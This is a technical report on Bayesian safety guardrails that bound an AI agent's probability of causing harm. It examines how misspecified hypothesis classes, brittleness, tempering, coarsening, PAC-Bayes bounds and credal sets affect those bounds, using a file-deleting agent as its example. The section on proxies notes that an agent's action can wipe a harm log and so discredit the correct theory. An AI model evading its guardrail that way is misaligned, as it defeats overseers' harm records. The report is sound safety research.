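More observations make the problem worse. After 10,000 of them, the agent will have deleted about ten files from backup drives and done harm about five times. The expected odds still favour the folder theory by about 10⁷⁶ to one, because its thousands of slightly better predictions about duplicates outweigh its five very bad ones about harm. The backup theory would be closer to the truth than the folder theory only if backup drives made up more than about 0.7% of cases.

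The log-likelihood provides some protection against this. As Jewson notes, the penalty for an event grows without limit as the probability a theory gave it approaches zero. If the folder theory gave harm on backup drives zero probability, the first harmful deletion there would eliminate it. But the theory could put the risk at 10⁻¹⁸ and still, just barely, be the closest.

A designer who noticed the problem could add a theory that is right about both folders and backups, and the bound would work again, but the example assumes that nobody did. The example is artificially clean, but the same thing happens with standard statistical models. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, consider a bell curve fitted to data from some other distribution. The closest bell curve has the right mean and standard deviation whatever the true shape is, but it can understate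 the chance of landing at least six standard deviations from the mean by a factor of about 14 million. They call that extreme case almost perverse, since even a moderate amount of data would expose it. A distribution that resembles a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails, where rare disasters happen, is more plausible and much harder to detect.

### Confident and wrong

A guardrail could allow for error by using the spread of the posterior as well as its centre. The usual tool is a credible set, a set of parameter values that together hold, say, 95% of the posterior weight. If the model is correct and the data are plentiful, such a set contains the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that this rate generally does not hold when the model is wrong, even if the set only has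 to contain the parameter value that brings the model closest to the truth.

In their example, measurements are scattered around an unknown mean with standard deviation $\sigma$, but the model assumes a standard deviation of 1. The credible interval has the right centre, but its width depends on the assumed standard deviation. If $\sigma$ is 10, a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean about 16% of the time, however many measurements there are. This percentage falls towards zero as $\sigma$ grows. If $\sigma$ is well below 1, the interval is wider than it needs to be. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) finds that credible sets can also be too narrow or too wide in models with several layers of unknowns.

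The posterior can also put almost all its weight on one theory and later on another. Bengio and colleagues show this with a fair coin in Remark B.1 of their appendix. One theory gives heads a probability $p$ above one half, another gives it $1-p$, and each has prior weight one half. The class formally includes the correct theory, that the coin is fair, but with prior weight zero. The two biased theories are equally far from the truth, so the log of the posterior odds of the first against the second is a random walk that moves up by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ with each head and down by the same amount with each tail. The walk makes ever larger swings in both directions, so with probability 1 each theory's weight comes arbitrarily close to both 1 and 0 infinitely often.

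Suppose $p$ = 0.8, and the heads-heavy theory gives some action a 1% chance of harm while the tails-heavy theory gives it 60%. Each extra head multiplies the odds on the heads-heavy theory by four. Under the i.i.d. bound, a surplus of three heads lowers the guardrail's reported limit from 60% to 1%. Under the bound for dependent data with $\alpha$ = 10⁻⁶, this takes a surplus of ten, but a fair coin needs only 100 flips on average to give one side a lead of that size. The limit then moves between 1% and 60% forever, depending on which side is ahead.

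The example in this remark uses flips of a fair coin, which are i.i.d. The bound fails because the truth has no positive prior weight, as Bengio and colleagues write in the remark. The example therefore shows that the simplest bound can fail even on i.i.d. data when the truth is missing from the hypothesis class. It proves nothing about dependent data, although they cite it in the main text to show that the i.i.d. assumption is necessary.

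Theories are rarely exactly tied. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) discuss a near-tie between theories that put the chance of heads at 0.2 and 0.8. If the true chance is 0.6, the posterior settles on 0.8, but only after far more flips than it would need if 0.8 were correct. In a large class, many more bad theories have a chance of being ahead at any given moment because the posterior settles so slowly.

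### The regression experiments

Grünwald and van Ommen tested this on linear regression, one of the most common tools in statistics. They simulated data in which an outcome equals 0.1 times the sum of four predictors, plus noise. The hypothesis class contained linear models with 0 to 50 predictors and standard priors. Every model assumed the noise has the same variance everywhere.

In the control experiment that assumption was true, with a variance of 1/40. In the other experiment they tossed a fair coin for each data point. If it landed heads, all the predictors and the outcome were zero. If it landed tails, the point was ordinary but had a noise variance of 1/20, so the average noise variance matched the control. The points at zero lie exactly on the true line and seem harmless, and the closest theory in the class still has the right four predictors and the right coefficients.

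The Bayesian method worked very well with the correct model. With the wrong model, its squared error, averaged over 30 runs, was about three times that of the closest theory until about 100 observations. The posterior moved towards models with far too many predictors, and the method underestimated its own error. It eventually recovered, but very slowly, and even more slowly when the class allowed 100 predictors. In the control experiment, raising the limit from 50 to 100 predictors made essentially no difference.

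The comparison between 50 and 100 predictors matters for the argument that a broad prior is enough. Extra theories worsen predictions only slightly when the class contains the true theory, but they can delay recovery when it doesn't. The graphs suggest that with unlimited predictors the method would never recover. Grünwald and Langford had already proved in 2007 that this can happen in a more artificial classification problem with an infinite class. So Bengio and colleagues' suggestion that the closest theories can replace the true one may need further conditions for the large classes they have in mind.

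The failure is a little surprising, because the total log-loss of the theories' averaged prediction stays close to that of the closest theory even if every theory is wrong. The posterior achieved this by mixing several bad theories into a prediction unlike any of them. In a linear model, a single theory with a good log-loss must also have a good squared error, but a mixture need not. This affects the cautious set too, because the guardrail takes its harm estimates from individual theories, and the mixture's good log-loss is no evidence that any theory in the set is close to the truth.

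Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they deliberately chose data that would cause trouble, and they leave open how often real data behave this way. The effect was smaller when the easy points were only close to zero. Changing the prior mostly didn't help. Their remedy is to give the data less weight in Bayes' rule. A class that included models with uneven noise would have avoided the trouble entirely, as a defender of broad priors could point out, but the designer would have to think of uneven noise or use a prior broad enough to give it useful weight.

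### How small an error is enough

Owhadi and colleagues proved two theorems showing that a nearly correct model need not give a nearly correct posterior. They measure how far apart two distributions are by their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

In the first theorem, a statistician starts with a model and a prior, and a critic may shift every distribution in the model by some small distance. The theorem requires the model to give vanishingly small probability to any exact value, as most models of continuous quantities do. If the instruments record the data finely enough, the critic can find a shifted model whose posterior estimate is as high as the highest value in the original model, and another whose estimate is as low as the lowest. The result holds for any quantity, any data and any number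 of observations. If a class contains harm probabilities from 0.1% to 60%, two nearly identical versions of it could lead to estimates of 0.1% and 60%.

The second theorem concerns a statistician who fixes only a finite list of features of the distribution, for example its first ten moments. Under weak conditions, the priors that match these features can again give any posterior answer within the possible range.

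A simple example shows the method behind the first theorem. Suppose the data are a single number between 0 and 1, which turns out to be 0.5. The critic changes the original model by cutting the probability of values very close to 0.5 by a factor of a billion, except in theories whose mean is near 1. The range is so narrow that the two models are almost indistinguishable. But the observation fell in that range, so it rules out nearly every theory except those whose mean is near 1, and the estimated mean jumps from 0.5 to almost 1.

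The obvious objection is that the critic has seen the data before altering the model. Owhadi and colleagues reply that any analysis of the worst prior has this feature, so rejecting their result for that reason means rejecting the practice of testing conclusions against a range of priors. They concede that one could also reasonably measure robustness by how the estimates vary over data that nobody has chosen in advance. They answer the objection that the altered models look absurd by saying that these are only the extreme cases of a general instability. They also show that the effect weakens if one limits how far the altered models may change the probability of the data. In an example where the prior estimate can be at most 0.5, the posterior estimate can reach 0.8 if the limit is a factor of two either way, and 0.99 if it is a factor of ten.

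Bayesian inference is robust when there are only finitely many possible outcomes, so the brittleness theorems don't threaten a guardrail whose only possible observations are "harm" and "no harm". They probably do threaten one that treats a whole document as a single observation, because any particular document has a tiny probability. In *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), Owhadi and Scovel write that the instability doesn't seem to come mainly from the Bayesian method and occurs more generally.

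The brittleness theorems are weaker evidence against harm bounds than the folder example. They show that a nearly correct model can give a terrible answer, but not that it usually will. If a designer fixes the hypothesis class before seeing any data, it is very unlikely to have a gap exactly where the data fall. But an attacker who knows the model and can choose some of the data can make them fall in a gap deliberately.

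A simpler construction in the same paper directly concerns realizability. It starts with a prior that excludes every theory within some distance of the truth, then moves one billionth of that prior's weight to theories at and immediately around the truth. The two priors are practically the same, but as data accumulate, the posterior from the altered prior converges to the truth, while the posterior from the original always stays at least that distance away.

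### Is checking the assumption circular?

Much depends on whether the truth has any weight, so an operator would like to check. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a short unsigned draft from 2026, argues that an operator can't check this without already having what the bound was meant to provide. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the draft under its rule against text written with language models, so nobody has reviewed it.

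*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the guarantee depends on realizability, the assumption that the class contains a theory that models the world correctly in every detail relevant to harm. To confirm this for a system that works in open-ended settings, someone would have to verify that the system's model of the world is adequate. That was the original safety problem, and anyone who could settle it wouldn't need the bound. The draft adds that if realizability fails, there is no approximate version of the bound to fall back on. It still describes the theorem as a sound first step whose gaps are open mathematical problems, and it doesn't present its objection as a refutation.

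The charge of circularity is too strong as a point of logic. Knowing that a class contains the true theory is much less than knowing which theory is true, and the bound helps get from the first to the second. Without examining any theory in the class, a person can also have general reasons to believe that it is wide enough, such as the argument from the Church–Turing thesis, and there is no circularity if those reasons are good.

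The argument holds up better as a point about verification. Observations can show that a class is wrong, but not that it is right. In the folder example, an operator who looked at backup drives separately would find about five harmful deletions in ten, a result with probability about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ under the folder theory. That check would expose the error, but only after five harmful deletions, and only if someone thought to separate the backups. Owhadi and colleagues likewise accept that statisticians can detect gross misspecification in advance, but say that one usually cannot be sure a model is correct.

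### How gracefully the bound degrades

The claim that no guarantee remains is easier to test, because the proof of the bound for dependent data can be extended slightly. The derivation is new to this report.

Let the true process $\tau^*$ be missing from the class. Suppose the class does contain a theory $\tau^\circ$ that is nearly right, in the sense that for every possible sequence of $T$ observations,

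$$P_{\tau^*}(z_{1:T})\;\le\;K\,P_{\tau^\circ}(z_{1:T})$$

The truth never makes a sequence more than $K$ times as probable as $\tau^\circ$ does. Choose $\alpha$ below $\delta P(\tau^\circ)$, and let $E$ be the collection of sequences on which $\tau^\circ$ drops out of the cautious set at some point. If $\tau^\circ$ were true, the original theorem would give $E$ a probability of at most $\delta$. The real probability of $E$ is therefore

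$$\sum_{z_{1:T}\in E}P_{\tau^*}(z_{1:T})\;\le\;K\sum_{z_{1:T}\in E}P_{\tau^\circ}(z_{1:T})\;\le\;K\delta$$

So with probability at least $1-K\delta$, the nearly right theory stays in the cautious set throughout, and the guardrail's figure is at least as high as that theory's estimate of harm. Let $e(x)$ be the amount by which $\tau^\circ$ underestimates the harm of action $x$, or zero if it doesn't. Then, up to time $T$,

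$$P(H=1\mid x,\tau^*,D)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\in C_t^\alpha}P(H=1\mid x,\tau,D)+e(x)$$

The bound is now weaker in two ways. It may fail with probability $K\delta$ instead of $\delta$, and even when it holds, the guardrail's figure may be too low by $e(x)$. If $\tau^\circ$ is exactly right, $K$ is 1 and $e(x)$ is zero, which gives back the original theorem. A slight error in $\tau^\circ$ therefore weakens the guarantee but does not remove it.

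It does wear out. Suppose the truth never makes the next observation more than 1% more probable than $\tau^\circ$ does. Over 1,000 steps these errors can compound to

$$K=1.01^{1000}\approx 21{,}000$$

With $\delta$ = 0.01, the product $K\delta$ exceeds 1 after 463 steps, and from then on the inequality gives no guarantee. Each tenfold reduction in $\delta$ adds only 231 steps and requires the same reduction in $\alpha$, which lets more theories into the cautious set.

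This worst case can occur if $\tau^\circ$ assigns a probability of about 1% at each step to some event that never happens. A theory that is slightly too pessimistic about an observable harm loses weight in this way. Errors that partly cancel are much less damaging. If the truth is a fair coin and $\tau^\circ$ puts heads at 50.5%, then after 1,000 flips the ratio exceeds 2.8 on only about 0.1% of sequences. One can set those sequences aside and add their probability to the chance of failure. With $\delta$ = 0.01, the guarantee then lasts for about 15,000 flips instead of 463. But any fixed divergence from the truth eventually adds up. In the folder example, the backup theory makes no error about harm on backup drives, yet after 1,000 observations the data are typically about 700 million times as probable under the truth as under the backup theory.

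The same compounding appears in the brittleness results. When Owhadi and colleagues let the probability of each data point vary by a factor of $\gamma$ either way, the highest posterior estimate in their example becomes $1/(1+\gamma^{-2n})$ after $n$ points. With $\gamma = 1.01$, the estimate is 0.88 after 100 points and practically 1 after 1,000.

Data can provide evidence about $K$, because a theory that keeps predicting observations badly loses posterior weight to its rivals. But they may provide none about $e(x)$ if the action is unlike anything in the data.

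## The view that the posterior should be repaired

Many statisticians accept that their models are wrong but still want a prior and a posterior, so they change the update rule to limit the damage. Most of this work is called *generalised Bayes*, and some of the newest is called *post-Bayesian*. It starts from another definition of the posterior. As Jewson explains, Bayes' rule picks the weights that minimise the sum of two terms. The first is the theories' average log-loss on the data, where log-loss is minus the log of the probability a theory assigned to what happened. The second is the KL divergence of the weights from the prior, which penalises moving far from it. This definition doesn't require any theory to be true, and statisticians can change either term.

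### Giving the data less weight

*Tempering* raises every likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1 before multiplying by the prior:

$$w_\eta(\tau)\;\propto\;P(\tau)\,P_\tau(z_{1:n})^{\eta}$$

At $\eta=1$ this is Bayes' rule, and at $\eta=0$ the posterior never leaves the prior. At $\eta=0.1$, a thousand observations count as a hundred.

The difficulty is choosing $\eta$. Grünwald and van Ommen use a method called SafeBayes, which tries a list of values such as 1, 1/2 and 1/4. For each value, it goes through the data in order, computing the tempered posterior from the earlier observations and using the posterior weights to average the theories' log-losses on the next one. It then picks the $\eta$ with the smallest sum of these averages.

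The usual Bayesian criterion instead uses the log-loss of the averaged prediction. It tends to select an $\eta$ close to 1 even when the model is wrong, because a mixture of theories can predict well even if each of them predicts badly. The two criteria nearly agree when the posterior has settled on theories that make the same predictions, so SafeBayes chooses a small $\eta$ only when the ordinary posterior fails to settle. In one version of the regression problem, with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose about 0.4 and predicted far better than standard Bayes. When the model was correct, it did hardly any worse than standard Bayes.

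SafeBayes doesn't help in the folder example, where the closest theory, the folder theory, is wrong about backup drives. The ordinary posterior already settles on that theory. Since the theory has the lowest average log-loss, $\eta=1$ reaches it fastest and so has the lowest expected total log-loss. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend their method for tasks in which the closest theory is also the best one for the purpose, as it was in their regressions. The folder theory is not the best one for predicting harm on backup drives.

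Setting a lower $\eta$ by hand only delays the error. At $\eta=0.1$, the folder theory builds up the same lead after ten times as many observations. Letting $\eta$ shrink as data accumulate may not be enough either. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) shows that this cuts the effective sample size from $n$ to $n\eta$. If $\eta=1/\sqrt n$, a million observations count as a thousand, and the folder theory's lead still grows without limit.

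Tempering does more for a theory that is only slightly wrong. The following argument is new and doesn't come from these papers. Suppose the truth never makes the next observation more than $k$ times as probable as a nearly right theory $\tau^\circ$ does. After one observation, the likelihood ratio of any rival to $\tau^\circ$ has an expected value of at most $k$. Raising a quantity to a power below 1 is a concave operation, so the tempered ratio has an expected value of at most $k^\eta$. The inverse weight of $\tau^\circ$ is a weighted sum of such ratios, and Ville's inequality then gives

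$$\Pr(\tau^\circ\text{ leaves the cautious set by time }T)\;\le\;k^{\eta T}\,\delta$$

provided $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^\circ)$. With $k=1.01$ and $\delta=0.01$, the untempered guarantee runs out after 463 steps. At $\eta=0.1$ it lasts for about 4,600. The guardrail also takes about ten times as long to discard theories that exaggerate harm, and the amount by which $\tau^\circ$ itself underestimates harm stays the same.

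### Limiting how much the data can count

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, change the event on which the posterior conditions. Bayes' rule conditions on a theory having produced exactly the observed data. Their *coarsened posterior* conditions on the theory having produced data close to those observed, as measured by KL divergence. Since nobody knows how close, the distance gets a prior of its own, an exponential distribution with mean $1/c$. The result is approximately a tempered posterior with

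$$\eta_n=\frac{1}{1+n/c}$$

The effective sample size $n\eta_n$ is close to $n$ for small samples and never exceeds $c$, so the posterior never fully concentrates.

Miller and Dunson illustrate this with a fair coin whose recorded results are slightly corrupted. They allow for an error of about 0.02 in the proportion of heads, which gives $c=1{,}250$. When the records show 51% heads, the ordinary posterior eventually rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair, while the coarsened posterior still favours it. At 56% heads, both posteriors reject it.

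Coarsening can fix the folder example. The backup theory is about 0.02 nats from the truth, so a designer who expected errors of that size would set $c$ to about 50. The folder theory's lead then levels off at 50 × 0.0176 = 0.88 nats, and the backup theory keeps about 29% of the weight however long the agent runs. Both forms of the harm bound settle at 50%, which is the true risk.

But a guardrail that can't discard the backup theory also can't discard theories that cause false alarms. Suppose the folder theory is right, and its only rival differs only in putting the risk on backup drives at 50%. With equal prior weights and a cut-off $\alpha$ of 0.02, ordinary updating typically removes this rival after about 5,700 observations, including about six deletions from backup drives. With $c=50$, the rival's deficit never exceeds 0.04 nats, so the guardrail reports a 50% risk on backup drives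 forever. Miller and Dunson give such excess uncertainty as the method's main disadvantage. The designer also has to guess how wrong the hypothesis class is to set $c$.

*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) keeps weight on several theories without making that guess. Its method minimises the log-loss of the averaged prediction, whereas Bayes' rule minimises the average of the theories' log-losses. As data accumulate, the weights approach the mixture that predicts best, which is a single theory only if that theory is correct. In the folder example, the best mixture puts about 89% on the folder theory and 11% on the backup theory. Its averaged estimate for backup drives is only about 5.5%. The guardrail's figure is 50%, because the cautious set includes the backup theory at any cut-off up to about 0.1.

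That protection weakens as the dangerous case gets rarer. If the agent worked on backup drives once in ten million cases instead of once in a thousand, the best mixture would give the backup theory a weight of only about 0.05%. The method also has no simple rule for adding one observation at a time. *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (2026) adapts the idea to systems that estimate a changing state as data arrive.

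### Scoring theories on harm alone

Instead of limiting the influence of the data, a designer can change what the theories have to predict. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replace the log-loss with any loss $\ell$ that measures what the user cares about:

$$\pi(\theta\mid x)\;\propto\;e^{-\ell(\theta,x)}\,\pi(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the quantity of interest, $\pi(\theta)$ its prior and $x$ the data. To estimate a median, for example, one can use the absolute error as the loss $\ell$, without modelling the whole distribution. They argue that the update must have this form if processing two observations in turn is to give the same answer as processing them together.

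For the file-clearing agent, let the loss be the log-loss on whether a deletion from a backup drive did harm, and zero for everything in ordinary folders. The backup theory's mistakes about duplicates then no longer count against it, and it gains on the folder theory by about 0.0028 nats per observation. It needs about 3,600 observations to gain ten nats of evidence, or odds of about 22,000 to one. On average, those observations include between three and four deletions from backup drives, about two of them harmful. Each harmful deletion adds 6.2 nats, and each harmless one subtracts 0.7.

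This change also restores a guarantee. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) prove in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* that a loss-based posterior can be read as a set of beliefs only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends on the data alone. The harm-only loss qualifies because it is what Bayes' rule would use if all the theories agreed about duplicates and differed only about harm. Bengio and colleagues' proof for dependent data therefore still works, and it now requires only a theory that is right about harm rather than about everything. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\alpha$ below 0.005, the guardrail's figure for backup drives stays at 50% throughout with probability at least 99%.

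Other losses, such as the monetary cost of a mistake, generally fail McAlinn and Takanashi's test. The weights then describe a rule for making decisions, so a weight of 5% doesn't mean a 5% probability that a theory is true. The scale of the loss also becomes arbitrary. Multiplying the loss by ten doesn't change which theory does best, but it makes the posterior much more concentrated.

To repair the posterior, statisticians multiply the loss by a learning rate, which they often choose by resampling the data to see how often credible sets contain the right value. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) tested one such method at rates between a quarter and four times the calibrated rate. The higher rates produced intervals that missed the true value far too often. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (Sugasawa,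 2026) reduces the computation needed for calibration. But if the data contain no recorded harm, neither does any resample, so this kind of calibration gives little guidance on how confident to be about harm.

Scoring theories on harm alone also discards evidence. A good theory of how people use their files might predict a danger that has never occurred, and its accuracy about ordinary folders would be a reason to believe that prediction. Under a harm-only loss, that accuracy does not increase the theory's weight. Predicting new dangers is a large part of the case for a broad model of the world, and the repair gives up much of this ability in exchange for protection against irrelevant data.

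### A guarantee without a true theory

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") give generalised posteriors a guarantee that requires no correct theory. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, quote a standard one by Olivier Catoni. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all distributions $\rho$ at once,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\left[R(\theta)\right]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\left[\hat R_n(\theta)\right]+\frac{\lambda}{8n}+\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}$$

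The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\theta$ is a predictor or decision rule, whose loss on each observation lies between 0 and 1.
- $\hat R_n(\theta)$ is its average loss on $n$ i.i.d. observations, and $R(\theta)$ is its expected loss on a new observation from the same distribution.
- $\nu$ is a prior over predictors, fixed before anyone sees the data.
- $\rho$ is any other distribution over predictors, and it may depend on the data.
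- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)$ is the KL divergence of $\rho$ from the prior.
- $\delta$ is the probability with which the bound may fail.
- $\lambda$ is a positive constant, also fixed in advance.

The $\rho$ that minimises the right-hand side is a generalised posterior with learning rate $\lambda/n$. Bissiri and colleagues acknowledge the match but use the formula for a different purpose, to update beliefs coherently.

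This bound depends on prior weight only through its logarithm. For a single predictor with prior weight $2^{-100}$, the divergence is 69 nats. With $\delta=0.01$, 10,000 observations and the best $\lambda$, the predictor's true average loss is at most about 6 percentage points above its observed average. For a theory with the same prior weight, the cautious set would need an $\alpha$ below 10⁻³².

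The bound is so much easier to obtain because it limits only the average loss. Suppose the loss is 1 when a guardrail allows a harmful deletion and 0 otherwise, and that deletions in ordinary folders never do harm. A guardrail that allows every deletion then has an expected loss of 0.05%. With enough data, a PAC-Bayes bound would certify a figure close to that, even though half of all deletions from backup drives do harm.

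Dependent data are no obstacle. Chugg and colleagues prove bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, using supermartingales and Ville's inequality, as in the proof for the cautious set. Haddouche and Guedj independently obtained bounds of this kind that also cover losses with no upper limit. For losses between 0 and 1, one result of Chugg and colleagues implies that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $t$ and all $\rho$,

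$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\left[R_t(\theta)-\hat R_t(\theta)\right]\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{8}+\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda t}$$

$\hat R_t(\theta)$ is the average loss over the first $t$ steps. $R_t(\theta)$ is the average, over the same steps, of each step's expected loss given everything before it. The observations may depend on the past in any way. But the bound covers only steps already taken, not the next request. After 10,000 steps, one action that was certain to do harm raises $R_t$ by only 0.0001.

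### When harm is rare

A harm-only loss and a PAC-Bayes bound on harm both depend on records of harm. Two harmful deletions were enough to distinguish the folder theory from the backup theory, but catastrophes are far rarer, and no one can let them happen just to collect examples. Suppose one action in 100,000 causes a catastrophe, while under a rival theory the rate is one in a million. Each action provides on average only 0.000014 nats of evidence against the rival, so accumulating ten nats takes about 710,000 actions, including about seven catastrophes. Until then, a guardrail that uses the highest estimate in the cautious set may be safe, but that estimate depends mostly on the prior.

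Defenders of the repair can answer that proxies and near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Bengio and colleagues' framework allows their use, since it doesn't require the data to record harm directly. A near miss for the file-clearing agent would be deleting a file that somebody needed but that happened to have a spare copy.

Estimating the rate of harm from near misses works well if people already know how often near misses turn into harm. Suppose one action in 1,000 is a near miss, and engineers know from other systems that at most 1% of near misses end in harm. About 10,000 actions, including ten near misses, are then enough for a rough estimate that at most one action in 100,000 leads to harm. Without the near misses, establishing that limit with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 actions with no harm.

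If nobody knows the conversion rate, the advantage disappears. Suppose $N$ actions produce $m$ near misses and no harm. The near-miss rate is about $m/N$, and with 95% confidence at most about $3/m$ of near misses turn into harm. Multiplying the two gives

$$\frac{m}{N}\times\frac{3}{m}=\frac{3}{N}$$

This is the limit that $N$ harmless actions would have given without any record of near misses. The extra information has to come from outside the data, and the engineers' 1% may not apply to an unfamiliar kind of action.

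Proxies are even less reliable when the agent can affect them. Bengio and colleagues' theories of real harm and of *recorded* harm keep the same relative weights only while the log works. If the recording fails, the data fit the theory of recorded harm better, and the theory of real harm loses weight even though it is correct. Suppose the theory of real harm gave a 99% chance that the log would show harm, but an action wipes the log and it shows none. The odds against that theory rise about a hundredfold. If the two theories started with equal weights and the cut-off is 0.02, one such incident removes the theory of real harm from the cautious set.

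## The view that a single prior should be replaced by sets of models

When the data contain no recorded harm, a guardrail's estimate depends mostly on the prior, and two sensible people can choose different priors. Repairing the posterior doesn't settle which of them is right. Some statisticians and AI researchers therefore represent ignorance by a set of probability distributions, instead of choosing one, and bound harm by the worst distribution in the set.

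### From one prior to many

The statistician James Berger argued in the 1980s that nobody can write down a prior exactly in a finite amount of time. A *robust Bayesian* repeats the calculation for every prior in a plausible class and reports the range of answers. In the file example, the harm rate is 1% under theory A and 10% under theory B. If the prior weight of B may be anything from 10% to 90%, then after 20 harmless deletions the averaged estimate of harm for the next deletion lies between 1.1% and 6.2%, and a cautious guardrail would use the higher figure.

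Peter Walley went further in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. He treated the set of priors itself as the belief, with no need for an exact prior behind it, whereas a robust Bayesian can treat the set as a margin of error around one correct prior. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites the book as one of the standard foundations of the subject.

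*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the idea with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black equally if both are on the same urn, but they value either bet less on the second urn. No single prior explains this, because the chances of red and black add up to 1, so a Bayesian must value the two bets on either urn at $100 in total. A set of distributions explains it if people value each bet by its worst case. If the chance of red in the second urn can be anything from 40% to 60%, each bet has a 40% chance of winning in the worst case and is worth $40.

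Such a set is called a *credal set* if it is closed and convex. A convex set contains every mixture of its members. Adding the mixtures never changes the worst case, because an average of risks can't exceed the highest one.

Distributionally robust optimisation applies the same idea in engineering and finance. Analysts estimate a distribution, consider every distribution within some distance of it, and choose the decision with the lowest worst-case loss over that set.

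Varying the prior doesn't help if the truth is missing from the hypothesis class. Every prior in the file example divides its weight between A and B, so if the true rate is 30%, the range never reaches it. The set has to include distributions outside the original class. But a set can also be too wide to learn from. If B's prior weight may be anything up to 100%, no number of harmless deletions brings the top of the range below 10%. The brittleness theorems of Owhadi and colleagues describe an extreme case, where updating every model in a tiny neighbourhood can produce every possible answer.

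### The worst case near a trusted theory

Suppose a theory gives an action a probability $p$ of harm, and the truth lies within KL divergence $\varepsilon$ of that theory for this request. The true probability of harm, $q$, can be much higher than $p$, but only up to a limit set by $p$ and $\varepsilon$.

To find it, split the possible outcomes into harmful and harmless ones. The KL divergence of the truth from the theory then has three parts. The first compares the total probabilities of harm, $q$ and $p$. The other two compare how the truth and the theory spread their probability within the harmful outcomes and within the harmless ones. Those two parts can't be negative, so the first part alone is at most $\varepsilon$:

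$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

The left side is zero at $q=p$ and grows as $q$ rises above $p$. The worst-case harm is therefore the largest $q$ that satisfies the inequality. The distribution in the ball that attains it raises the total probability of harm to $q$ and keeps the theory's proportions within each group. If $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln(1/p)$, the worst case is certain harm.

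If $p=10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, then at $q=0.00157$ the first term is about 0.0116 and the second is about −0.0016, which add up to 0.01. So the worst-case risk is about 0.0016, or one in 640, compared with one in a million under the theory.

An error of 0.01 nats is small by ordinary standards, equivalent to giving a fair coin a 57% chance of heads. To keep the true risk within ten times the theory's estimate, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.000014. Lowering the theory's estimate from one in a million to one in a billion only reduces the worst case from about 0.0016 to about 0.0008. For rare harms, the guardrail's figure therefore depends mainly on how far the designer trusts the theory and very little on the theory's estimate.

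The formula also holds only if $\varepsilon$ limits the divergence on the request at hand. Data usually provide evidence about the average divergence over many requests, which is much weaker information. If the average is $\varepsilon$ and one kind of request makes up a share $s$ of them, the divergence on that kind can be as high as $\varepsilon/s$. If the average is 0.01 nats and the kind makes up 1 in 1,000 requests, the divergence can reach 10 nats, and the worst-case harm for $p=10^{-6}$ rises to about 76%. For kinds rarer than about 1 in 1,400, the worst-case harm is 100%.

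The folder theory shows the danger of using an average divergence to bound the risk of a specific kind of request. The theory was almost exactly right on average but badly wrong about backup drives. Its divergence from the truth was 0.0028 nats on average and about 2.8 nats on backup drives alone. It estimated the risk for backup drives at 0.1%. Putting that estimate and the average divergence into the formula would give a worst case of about 0.4%, but the true risk was 50%.

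One can draw a separate ball around the theory's prediction for every situation and action. Researchers often do this in robust Markov decision processes, which model step-by-step decisions where an adversary picks what happens next from a set of distributions. The theory must then be nearly right everywhere, but in general, realistic approximate models often break down outside particular regions, as Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. Most work of this kind also assumes that the agent trains in a simulation at the centre of the balls, so the simulation must satisfy realizability.

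### Hypotheses that leave things open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed *infra-Bayesianism* since 2020 for agents in a world too complex for them to model. It separates ordinary uncertainty, where an agent can reasonably assign probabilities, from *Knightian* uncertainty, where it has no grounds to do so. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis specifies some features of the world and leaves the rest open.

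Formally, the hypothesis gives each action a convex set of distributions over what may happen. At every step, nature may pick any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend on everything the agent has done so far. The agent assumes the worst choice and takes the action whose worst-case expected reward is highest:

$$a^*\in\arg\max_a\;\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r]$$

Here $M(a)$ is the set of distributions for action $a$, and $r$ is the reward. If the reward is 1 when no harm occurs and 0 otherwise, this rule picks the action with the lowest worst-case risk.

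Kosoy gives the example of a program that controls a city's traffic lights. Residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The hypothesis specifies the expected total number of trips but not the split between the two destinations, which may depend on the weather, the films on show or the light settings themselves. The program looks for settings that keep waiting times low for the worst possible split.

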